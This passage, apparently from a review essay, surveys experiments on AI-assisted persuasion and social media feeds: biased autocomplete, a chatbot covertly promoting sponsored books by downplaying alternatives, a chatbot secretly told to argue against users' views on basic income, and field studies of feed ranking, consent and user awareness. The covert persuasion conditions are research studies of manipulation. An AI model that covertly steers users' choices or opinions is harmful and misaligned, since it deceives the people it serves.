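Few participants noticed the bias in the assistant's suggestions. About three-quarters called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments, even though the suggestions had appeared in front of them while they typed.

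In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinion. This may be because people's own writing caused part of the shift. Someone who has just written a paragraph against fracking may adjust her opinion to fit it, or infer from it that she opposes fracking. The arguments she used may also come to mind more easily. A warning about the bias does not remove her paragraph or supply the arguments she left out. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. The researchers wonder whether a warning beside each suggestion would work better.

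About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggestions, and their opinions also ended up closer to the assistant's. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the study's lead author, thinks this suggests that seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift opinions. That is plausible, but participants chose whether to accept suggestions, and some may have ignored them because they already agreed and had their own words ready.

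A similar experiment in 2023 asked more than 1,500 people whether social media was good for society. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. Jakesch and colleagues, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), thought the change of opinion was probably temporary and no larger than the changes advertising ordinarily causes. The 2026 experiments did not follow people for long enough to find out whether such changes last.

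### A chatbot that sells books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared the influence of selected content with that of written content in a single shopping task. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick one book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored, so somebody choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

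| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and tried to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

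The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot argued openly, 22.3% of people reported some bias, and they were right about 80% of the books they named. People therefore failed to detect the bias mostly because they didn't suspect any. Judging by the figures for the search page, about one person in eight suspected bias there, but their guesses about which books the page favoured were little better than chance.

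Most people failed to notice the attempt to influence them on the search page, but this matters less because placement there did not detectably raise the rate at which they chose sponsored books above 20%.

The chatbot persuaded users largely by making the alternatives seem less appealing. It added caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two, while writing an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this. Readers can examine the praise a book receives, but it's harder for them to notice when another book gets less praise than it deserves.

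The warning and labels lowered the share choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anything from zero to a drop of about 12 points. The labelled version also ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different recruits, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment. Labels roughly doubled the detection score, but only to 35%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have read "Sponsored" as a fact about the book and not as a sign that the chatbot's advice was biased.

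After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot, and by 1.2 points among people who had used the search page.

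Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, which suggests that many did not care much which book they had picked. The experiment is therefore good evidence about choices that matter little to people, but weaker evidence about important ones such as choosing a pension.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

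In most persuasion experiments, the researchers tell people what to talk about. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and let people talk to it mostly about whatever they liked. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot worked normally for some people, but for others it had secret instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody. The instructions limited it to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. Some of the people with the normal chatbot also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

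Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which was barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

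Part of the gap arose because people seldom gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the people it was supposed to persuade had seen no mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's version, and by the end 60% had seen at least one mention.

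Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who actually received the arguments. The secret instructions had raised the share of people receiving them by 51 percentage points, so they divided the average effect by that share:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so rarity cannot explain the whole gap. The covert arguments were also shorter. Sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in the open one. A couple of sentences in a chat about household bills may make little impression.

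Timing probably mattered as well. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, but often weeks after a covert mention. The covert effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last day, and 0.059 among those with one in the last week. The effect seems to fade, although people who discuss money on a particular day may differ from those who don't. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows how long the larger effect lasted.

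The chatbot itself could persuade people. During the first four weeks, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with it, and similar instructions moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.101.

People with the secretly instructed chatbot did notice something, rating it slightly higher for "trying to persuade" them and for bias, by about 0.13 and 0.12 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they had used it just as much. These are averages, so we cannot tell from them how many people noticed. The open conversation was far more obvious and also far more persuasive, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people resist an influence once they recognise it. The study did not measure whether people thought their opinions had changed.

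Before consenting, all participants learned that they might encounter persuasive information, but not which topic it would cover or which side it would take. This resembles the open-ended consent a platform might ask for, and the small covert effect still occurred.

Velez and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to make a chatbot's persuasion both effective and hidden by changing its instructions. The covert bookseller seems to contradict this, since it nearly doubled how often people chose sponsored books and few of them noticed. But its customers had come for a recommendation, so every conversation gave it a chance to promote a book. They chose among unfamiliar books a few minutes later, with little at stake. An opinion about basic income is tied to a person's views on work, taxes and fairness, which makes it harder for two sentences from a chatbot to change it.

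### From written to selected content

The covert chatbot was held back by a lack of openings to make its arguments, but this limits a feed much less, at least if its ranking favours the topic. A feed can show a political video to someone who came for recipes, and she can easily swipe past it. It is less certain whether repeated exposure has a cumulative effect. People who received more of the chatbot's covert arguments did not change their views more, but hardly anyone received more than a few.

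A system that only selects content also has weaker tools for persuasion than one that writes it. The bookselling chatbot wrote a case for each book, adapted to what the reader had just said. It lost most of its influence when it could only order the books and not change their descriptions. The mock search engine could not write anything either, but it had persuasive pages about a candidate to rank, and people who read from the top mostly read one side. Feeds also contain a huge number of posts written to persuade. The search experiment is therefore a better guide to political or health content on a feed than the book rankings, which are closer to ordinary product listings.

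Bias is probably harder to notice in a selection of posts than in a text. Three-quarters of the essay writers missed a slant in the sentences on their screens. A feed can be slanted even if every post in it is fair, and to see this a user would need to know which posts it had left out. Outsiders can test a chatbot by sending it the same question many times, as Velez and colleagues recommend, but this is harder to do with feeds because no two people start with the same one.

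The findings on warnings apply least well to feeds. A warning helped people using a biased search page, who could scroll down and read the other side, but not people writing with a biased assistant that finished their sentences. A feed falls between these cases because the user can keep scrolling, but the same system chooses what comes next.

In all the persuasion experiments, the researchers also chose a side for the system to favour, so the question of which side it favoured had a correct answer. A feed that ranks by predicted engagement may push one user towards a political party and another towards a diet without anyone having chosen either. A user who wondered whether her feed was biased would not know which subject to check.

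## Field experiments on live platforms

Field experiments study people on their own accounts, with their own friends and existing opinions. Some change what a feed shows, then measure users' moods or politics. Others pay people to use an app less or to leave it, which helps show how far their use reflects what they want.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook left some emotional posts out of people's feeds to see whether this changed what those people posted. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results for 689,003 users in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the user loaded the feed. Comparison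 groups lost a similar number of posts at random.

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote, and 0.4 more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and 0.6 more positive ones. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations.

The experiment counted words and did not measure feelings, so a user whose friends seem subdued may hold back a cheerful post without feeling any less cheerful. Kramer and his co-authors argue that people copying what they read cannot be the whole explanation, because hiding negative posts also made people write more positive words. They also write that emotions spread without people's awareness, but they did not ask any users what they had noticed.

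### Terms of service as consent to research

Nobody told these users about the experiment. Kramer and his co-authors wrote that everyone who joined Facebook had agreed to its Data Use Policy, "constituting informed consent for this research". Cornell University, where two of them had worked on the study, decided that its ethics board had no authority over the experiment because Facebook had run it for its own purposes.

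After a public outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, published a formal warning to readers, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He noted that American research rules generally expect scientists to obtain informed consent and let people opt out. The rules did not bind Facebook, a private company, and he did not retract the paper, but he was concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed those principles.

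Ethicists disagreed too. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* reports that some thought the experiment acceptable and urged scientists to do more like it, while others objected. The paper itself takes the view that Facebook manipulated and harmed the participants. An average effect of one word per thousand makes harm to a typical user hard to see, but we can infer little from that about somebody who was already depressed that week.

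Accepting the policy was not informed consent in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, since users could not authorise an experiment they had never heard of. The policy's wording may not even have covered research at the time, as *Forbes* reported in 2014 that Facebook added the word "research" four months after the experiment.

A better argument in Facebook's defence is that the company was already hiding most posts from most users, using a formula whose emotional effects nobody had published. It seems odd to demand consent for a one-week test of that formula but not for its everyday use. One could conclude either that the test needed no special consent or that the ordinary feed needs more consent than it gets. The effect was small, which favours the first conclusion, at least for this experiment.

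### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

In most of the later experiments, the researchers told people they were in a study. The largest such project took place around the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, an announcement by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings.

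In a three-month experiment reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a feed with the newest posts first and left the others with the usual ranking. The sample was about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though those on Facebook saw less abuse. Their political attitudes did not detectably change, including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other.

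Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that the comparison group did not see Facebook's usual feed. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, partly to reduce false claims of voter fraud. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in that period. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so much of that gap may have been temporary. It is hard to say how much, because the timing of most of the changes is not public.

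The objection mainly concerns misinformation. It matters less for polarisation, although a ranked feed with unusually little misinformation would also be a poor test of whether the normal feed divides people.

A second objection is that the experiment could reliably detect only changes in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations or more. Polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over forty years, or roughly 0.03 a year. The surveys reached people after about six weeks on average, so a feed could have caused a year's growth in that time and been only just detectable.

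### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In a study published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds without changing either. In February 2023 they collected both feeds for each of 806 users and asked the users about individual tweets.

Of the political tweets the ranking selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Users said the selected political tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. Overall, they slightly preferred the tweets the ranking selected, but they did not prefer the political ones.

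The study is direct evidence that clicks are a poor guide to what people want, at least in politics. It is weaker evidence about the feed as a whole, where the ranking did slightly better than chronological order. People may also tell researchers that they want calmer political content than they actually enjoy. Because nobody's feed changed, the study cannot show whether the angrier tweets had any lasting effect.

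Milli and colleagues also worked out what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. The feed would contain less anger and hostility, but also fewer tweets from the other side of politics, since people tended to rate those low. A feed that follows people's stated preferences may therefore narrow what they read.

### Reranking hostile posts

Researchers can now rerank a feed without the platform's help by asking users to install a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024 and reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the study in 2025.

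A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others for a week. Each group had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed.

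People who saw fewer hostile posts finished the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 0-to-100 scale. People who saw more finished 2.5 degrees colder, although the extension had added only about 11 posts a day on average. Short surveys inside the feed also found changes of about five points in anger and four in sadness, but a survey the day after the experiment found no difference in emotions.

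The researchers then asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X. About three-quarters had noticed nothing, and the others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. The participants knew they were in an experiment and that the extension was running, which should have made them more alert than ordinary users.

During those weeks, a gunman shot at Donald Trump, and Joe Biden left the presidential race, so someone who felt angrier than usual would have had other explanations for it. A two-degree change is also small enough that people might not notice it even if they were looking for it. The result therefore shows that people missed a small influence, but not whether they would miss a large one.

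The sample was limited to Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and had at least some politics in their feeds. The main estimate is imprecise, since the true effect of hiding hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to four degrees. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted beyond a day.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a longer experiment. It tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 users for up to six months around the 2024 election. One ranking promoted thoughtful posts and demoted abusive ones, another added news from a range of reliable outlets, and a third showed posts that both parties' supporters would probably like. Taken together, the alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees, or reduced an index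 of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations.

The participants did not know which ranking they had. Those with experimental rankings reported slightly worse experiences than people with the normal feeds, by 0.038 standard deviations. The ranking that added news and one that showed posts defying political stereotypes accounted for most of the difference. Both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow. Users may therefore sense that a feed has become less pleasant without knowing what has changed, though participants were not asked to explain their answers.

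The new rankings had little effect on engagement. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. But the extension worked only on computers, and most people use these platforms mainly on their phones. Only three of the ten main outcomes changed detectably, and news knowledge and wellbeing were not among them. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that the people who dropped out were different.

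### Switching X's ranking on and off

These experiments used rankings designed by researchers. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested the ranking that X itself was using in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and about three-quarters of the participants were using the ranked feed when the study began. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

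This gave the researchers two experiments at once. Some people switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one, and others switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one. The researchers compared each group with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on (percentage points) | Effect of switching off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
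| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the ranking on moved people's opinions to the right. This shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. Switching the ranking on did not detectably change which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties, and switching it off had no detectable effects.

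Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by what people did while the ranking was on. The ranking showed them more conservative posts, more posts from political activists, and less than half as many posts from news organisations. Some people responded by following conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so the activists' posts would still appear after that person turned the ranking off. The researchers checked the chronological feeds of people who had switched the ranking on and found about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

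The finding may also explain why the 2020 experiment found no political effect. That experiment only removed the ranking, and by then most participants had probably spent years following accounts the ranking had shown them.

The study did not switch the same people onto the algorithmic feed and then off it, so it does not directly show that the opinions would have lasted. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it. They were older and better educated on average, and may have differed in ways that made them respond more strongly. Gauthier and colleagues got much the same results after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality. The study covered one platform under one owner in one summer, so opinions may not shift in the same direction elsewhere.

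Participants knew which feed they had because they had to select it themselves. Knowing the source of the influence did not stop it from affecting their opinions, and the same was true in several of the persuasion experiments. The experiment measured participants' opinions, but not whether they thought the feed had changed those opinions.

Switching off the ranked feed apparently did not undo its effects. This matters for consent because being able to withdraw later is a large part of what makes it reasonable to agree to something unfamiliar. Someone who tries a ranked feed for two months can leave it, but she will still be following the accounts she started following while using it. She chose those accounts and can unfollow them at any time, but she would have to realise that they had changed her feed, and perhaps her opinion of Ukraine's president.

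### Habit and temptation

Many people say they spend more time on their phones than they want to. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to measure how much more. They recruited about 2,000 American Android users in spring 2020 and followed them for about twelve weeks. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants had been using for about two and a half hours a day.

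A person may open an app out of habit, or because it is hard to resist in the moment even though she had planned not to open it. Allcott and his co-authors call the second cause temptation. Both causes lead to heavy use, so counting hours cannot separate them, and the economists used a different treatment for each.

For three weeks, researchers paid some people about $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, to measure habit. If habit played no part, these people would return to their old level of use as soon as the payments stopped.

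| Period | Effect on daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with payments | 56 minutes less |
| Next three weeks | 19 minutes less |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes less |

About a third of the reduction in app use persisted in the three weeks after the payments ended, and about a fifth in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had evidently reduced people's desire to use them.

To measure temptation, the researchers gave some people a tool for setting daily limits on their own future app use, without paying them to use it. People who expect to use their phones exactly as much as they want have no reason to restrict themselves, so setting a limit low enough to constrain their use is a sign that they expect to use their phones more than they want. Most people set such limits, and those with access to the tool spent about 22 minutes less per day on the apps studied, a reduction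 of 16%.

The 31% figure comes from a mathematical model that uses these results. The response to payments shows how much people cut back when use costs them more, and the reduction that remains after the payments end shows how strong the habit is. The limits show how much use people would like to prevent. When temptation is removed from the model, long-run use of the apps falls by about 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This is more than double the effect of the limits, partly because a lasting reduction weakens the habit, which reduces use further.

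Participants predicted their future use fairly well, though they tended to guess a little low, and their use of limits shows that they knew about the temptation. They seemed to understand habit less well. The researchers announced the payments three weeks in advance, and someone who knew that cutting down early makes it easier to cut down later would have started at once, but hardly anyone did.

The experiment gives real-world support to Kleinberg and colleagues' warning, drawn from their model of impulsive and considered selves, that use can exceed what people want. But the 31% was estimated with a model rather than observed directly. The participants had answered social media advertisements for a study of phone use, so they may have worried about their phone use more than most people do. Much of the country was also in lockdown at the time. The study cannot separate the effect of the ranking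 from other reasons people use their phones, such as messages from friends or having nothing better to do.

The estimate that temptation accounts for 31% of use weakens the argument that users have endorsed every hour they spend on an app. It doesn't show that they had not consented to that 31%, because the calculation gives priority to what people wanted in advance, and a person may reasonably change her mind in the evening. By the same estimate, about two-thirds of the time would remain if temptation disappeared.

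### Paying for everyone to leave

People have reasons besides weak self-control for using an app they would rather be without. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth asked more than a thousand American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students' answers could affect how much they were paid, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

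The researchers first asked how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate her account while everyone else stayed. The average was about $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the usual method in economics, this means the apps are worth a good deal to their users. The researchers then asked about a plan in which other students at the same university would leave too. The average student would have paid about $28 for this to happen on TikTok and $10 on Instagram, even though she would lose her own account as well.

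The two answers are consistent. Compared with carrying on as usual, being the only one off TikTok is $59 worse for a student, and being off it along with everyone else is $28 better. A student who leaves by herself is therefore $87 worse off than one whose classmates leave with her. So most of her loss comes from being the only one who hasn't seen the videos, rather than from missing the videos themselves.

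This is the best evidence that some people would lose a lot by refusing a feed. The student can delete TikTok, and no single company or classmate forces her to keep it. But her continued use shows only that she prefers being on the app to being left out, not that she is glad it exists. A better consent form would not help her, since she may already understand the app perfectly well.

The students had to imagine a campus without TikTok, and they may have imagined it as more pleasant than it would be. College students also live unusually close together and follow the same things, so the pressure is probably weaker among groups such as retired people. Some may have wanted a four-week break but not a permanent end. Opinions also varied around the averages, and many students, including about half of those on Instagram, did not want everyone to leave. Like the 31% figure, the result concerns whole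 platforms. It does not show that ranking traps people, since students would also feel left out if they were not on a chronological Instagram.

### One video in four hundred

In the Chinese sleep campaign described earlier, celebrities told viewers to go to bed and late-night use went up. This is the clearest case of a ranking system amplifying a small change. The platform's average user gets about 400 videos a day, and the campaign boosted at most one reminder per user. Fewer than one in five people in the treated group received any reminder, compared with about one in fifty in the other group.

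Luo and colleagues estimate that the boost raised late-night use by 93% among people who saw a reminder because of it. They get this figure by dividing the average effect by the share of people the boost reached. But the percentage is misleading because it is relative to the average late-night use of everyone in the study, including the third or so who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week. The people the boost reached were by definition up late and presumably already watched far more than average, so their own use must have risen by a smaller proportion.

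Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the treated group. Game videos also took up about 4% more of people's feeds than before, sport and anime gained a little, and books, cars and farming declined. Luo and colleagues argue that the system had learned from people's responses, because categories closer to celebrity entertainment gained more, and use of live streams, which a different system handles, did not change.

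That explanation is reasonable, but the changes in the feed look too small to account for so much extra viewing. Celebrity videos, which the system had supposedly undersupplied, started at 2% of the feed and gained only about 1.5% during the campaign. The researchers, who could not inspect the system itself, suggest that it also got better at choosing videos within each category, which would be harder to see in their data.

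Nobody asked the users what they noticed or whether they were happier. If the system did find videos they liked more, some users may have found the extra viewing worthwhile, while others may have just lost sleep. Even with records of 200,000 people, researchers cannot distinguish these outcomes without asking users how they felt afterward.

### Small averages and large claims

Most of these experiments found political effects of a few hundredths of a standard deviation. Critics often describe feeds as powerful enough to divide a country, and there are several reasons why that can be consistent with such small measured effects.

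An average can hide a large effect on a few people. An average shift of two degrees could mean that everybody moved by two, or that one person in ten moved by twenty and the rest not at all. Piccardi and colleagues compared broad groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and found no differences in the effect that they could distinguish from chance. But a small number of unusually susceptible people could be spread across all of those groups.

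The experiments also make only small changes, comparing one version of a feed with another, often on one device, among people who have already used ranked feeds for years. Leaving a platform altogether is a larger change and has had somewhat larger effects. When Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American elections, a broad index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations. But much of that drop came from a question about what news people had seen, and their feelings towards the two parties did not clearly change.

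Experiments on separate individuals cannot measure effects that appear only when a whole group changes at once. If X demoted hostile posts for everyone, people might write fewer of them, and politicians and journalists who want attention might change their tone. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to do more than their experiment did, though their design could not show how much more. The students who would leave TikTok only if their classmates did too are another example.

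Finally, tiny effects add up across a large population. Kramer and his co-authors calculated that an effect of 0.001 standard deviations, too small to notice in a single user, would still have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on Facebook in 2013.

These are reasons why the total effect might be larger than the experiments suggest, but they are not evidence that it is, and some evidence points the other way. American polarisation was already growing two decades before social media, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest in the groups least likely to use the internet. Other rich countries took up the same platforms without a consistent rise in polarisation. Feeds are unlikely to be the main cause of polarisation, even if they contribute.

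The experiments found much larger effects on how people spend their time than on what they believe. Removing the ranking in 2020 greatly reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram without detectably changing their politics, and the 31% estimate is far larger than any political effect reported here. These results give users more reason to worry about how a feed affects their time than how it affects their vote.

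Small effects on individuals can also add up to a large effect on society. An influence that moves each user by two degrees could matter a good deal in a close election, yet a user told about it in advance might reasonably say she didn't mind. Her consent would settle whether the platform had wronged her, but not whether it should do the same to a hundred million people, because she cannot consent for the others and her refusal would spare only herself.

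## Surveys of what users know and agree to

Someone who believes that Facebook shows her everything her friends post cannot have agreed to let software choose among those posts. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. Twenty-five of them (62.5%) did not know that the site filtered their feeds, although all but one of the 40 used Facebook every day.

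The researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted something for all her friends to see, then asked whether the post would appear in their own feeds. The 25 said it would, and thought that if they missed it, they must have scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The sample was too small and local to give a national figure, but about half of the participants worked or studied at the University of Illinois, so they were probably not unusually ill-informed.

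Some participants had noticed that posts were missing and had blamed their friends. The paper's title quotes one who had assumed they weren't close to someone because they rarely saw that person's posts. Eslami and colleagues also mention earlier research on users who blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, when the ranking kept showing the pictures because they were popular.

Of the 15 people who knew about the filter, 12 had noticed that they saw far more posts from some friends than from others. Only three had heard about it from other people or the news. So users can sometimes detect selection by themselves, at least when they know whose posts to expect, but this is much harder on a feed of videos by strangers.

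The researchers then showed everyone the posts that Facebook had left out. Those who had not known about the filter were surprised and angry at first, and people were most upset when the missing posts came from close friends and family. By the end of the session, most were satisfied with their feeds. Two to six months later, most said learning about the filter had not changed how satisfied they were, but people generally felt more in control and used Facebook more actively.

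This somewhat supports the view that users would accept selection if they were told about it. But these users had learned only which posts Facebook had hidden, not whether the selection had affected their moods or opinions.

### What users know now

General awareness of algorithmic selection is now high, at least in Britain. The *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, found that 85% of internet users said they knew that apps and sites use algorithms to tailor what people see, up from 81% a year earlier. This question is easier than the Sarah test because it mentions the algorithms.

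People who tell Ofcom that they know about algorithms may still not notice them. The Lisbon Council's *Attitudes towards social media algorithms* reports a 2025 survey of 3,351 people in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain. Half said that algorithms saved them time and found them relevant content, while 42% said they did not notice algorithms shaping their feeds.

Surveys rarely ask users what a ranking system is designed to achieve. The closest question in Ofcom's survey concerned a Google search for walking boots, in which the top four links were labelled "sponsored". Only 51% of search engine users correctly said those links came first solely because companies had paid. About a quarter thought they were the most popular results, and about a quarter thought they were the most relevant. Four in ten users were confident they could recognise advertising online but got this question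 wrong.

In that test, the answer was on the screen. A feed does not tell users why a post comes first, for example because they will probably reply to it, so they probably know even less about the reasons for the order. Many also do not know how to influence it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users did not know that the "Not interested" button was meant to change their recommendations.

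Fewer people know where a platform gets its information about them. Ofcom asked internet users about four methods of collecting data, including cookies and smartphone apps, and only a third knew about all four. People aged 16 to 24 were less likely to know about all four than those over 65 (19% compared with 43%), but they were more willing to accept data collection. Only 8% of them objected to companies ever collecting personal data, compared with 39% of the older group.

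Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) summarises a newer survey of 7,533 adults from autumn 2025. *Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical* (Price, 2026) reports that 89% of users in that survey knew that companies collected their data, but only 31% could identify how.

A user could know every way a company collects data about her and still not know what it has concluded about her. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked 963 American Facebook users to open the page where the site listed their supposed interests and traits for advertisers. Before the survey, 74% had not known that the list existed. After seeing it, about half were uncomfortable with it, and 27% said it did not describe them accurately. That list was in plain words, but the numbers that a modern ranking model stores about a user often have no plain-language equivalent.

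### Knowing more and doing less

Chung (2025), in *When knowing more means doing less*, surveyed 348 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those who knew more about algorithms trusted social media content less, but were also less inclined to correct misinformation, for example by posting a warning or reporting it. The correlation between knowledge of algorithms and corrective action was weak, at −0.23.

Chung suggests that they may have become cynical and decided that nothing they do will make a difference, but the survey did not measure cynicism. Users who know how ranking works may also stay silent because a reply counts as engagement and could spread a false post further, but that would not explain a reluctance to report it.

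In Chung's survey, heavier users of social media knew less about algorithms. If this is generally true, the people feeds influence most are the least able to give informed consent. But earlier studies found that heavier users knew more, and Chung's participants came from a crowdwork site, so the finding needs repeating. The survey also cannot show whether knowledge changed anyone's behaviour.

### The time it takes to read the terms

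Companies do describe some of their practices, in documents that few people open. In 2008, McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, worked out how long it would take an American to read the privacy policy of every website she visited in a year. They measured the policies of 75 popular sites and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which gave about ten minutes for a typical policy. From data on web use, they estimated that people visited 1,462 different sites a year:

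1,462 policies × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

This comes to about 40 minutes a day. The total ranged from 181 to 304 hours, depending on policy length and assumptions about web use. Skimming would take an estimated 154 hours, based on how long people in an online study needed to find one simple fact in a policy.

The calculation is a strong argument against expecting people to read every policy, but a weaker one against expecting them to read the policies for their feeds, since most people use only a few. In one later study, a privacy policy and terms of service based on LinkedIn's came to about 12,500 words, which would take about 50 minutes to read. At that length, someone with accounts on five networks could read everything in about four hours. Many people spend longer than that on their feeds in a week, so lack of time cannot fully explain why so few read any of these documents.

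### A first-born child and a kidney

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch studied what people agree to without reading. They invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service said it would share users' data with the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, and that users would give up their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight percent of the students missed these clauses.

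They then ran a similar experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, reported in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (2022). This time the terms required a kidney or other "redundant organ".

| | Students | Adults aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to the privacy policy without opening it | 74% | 77.6% |
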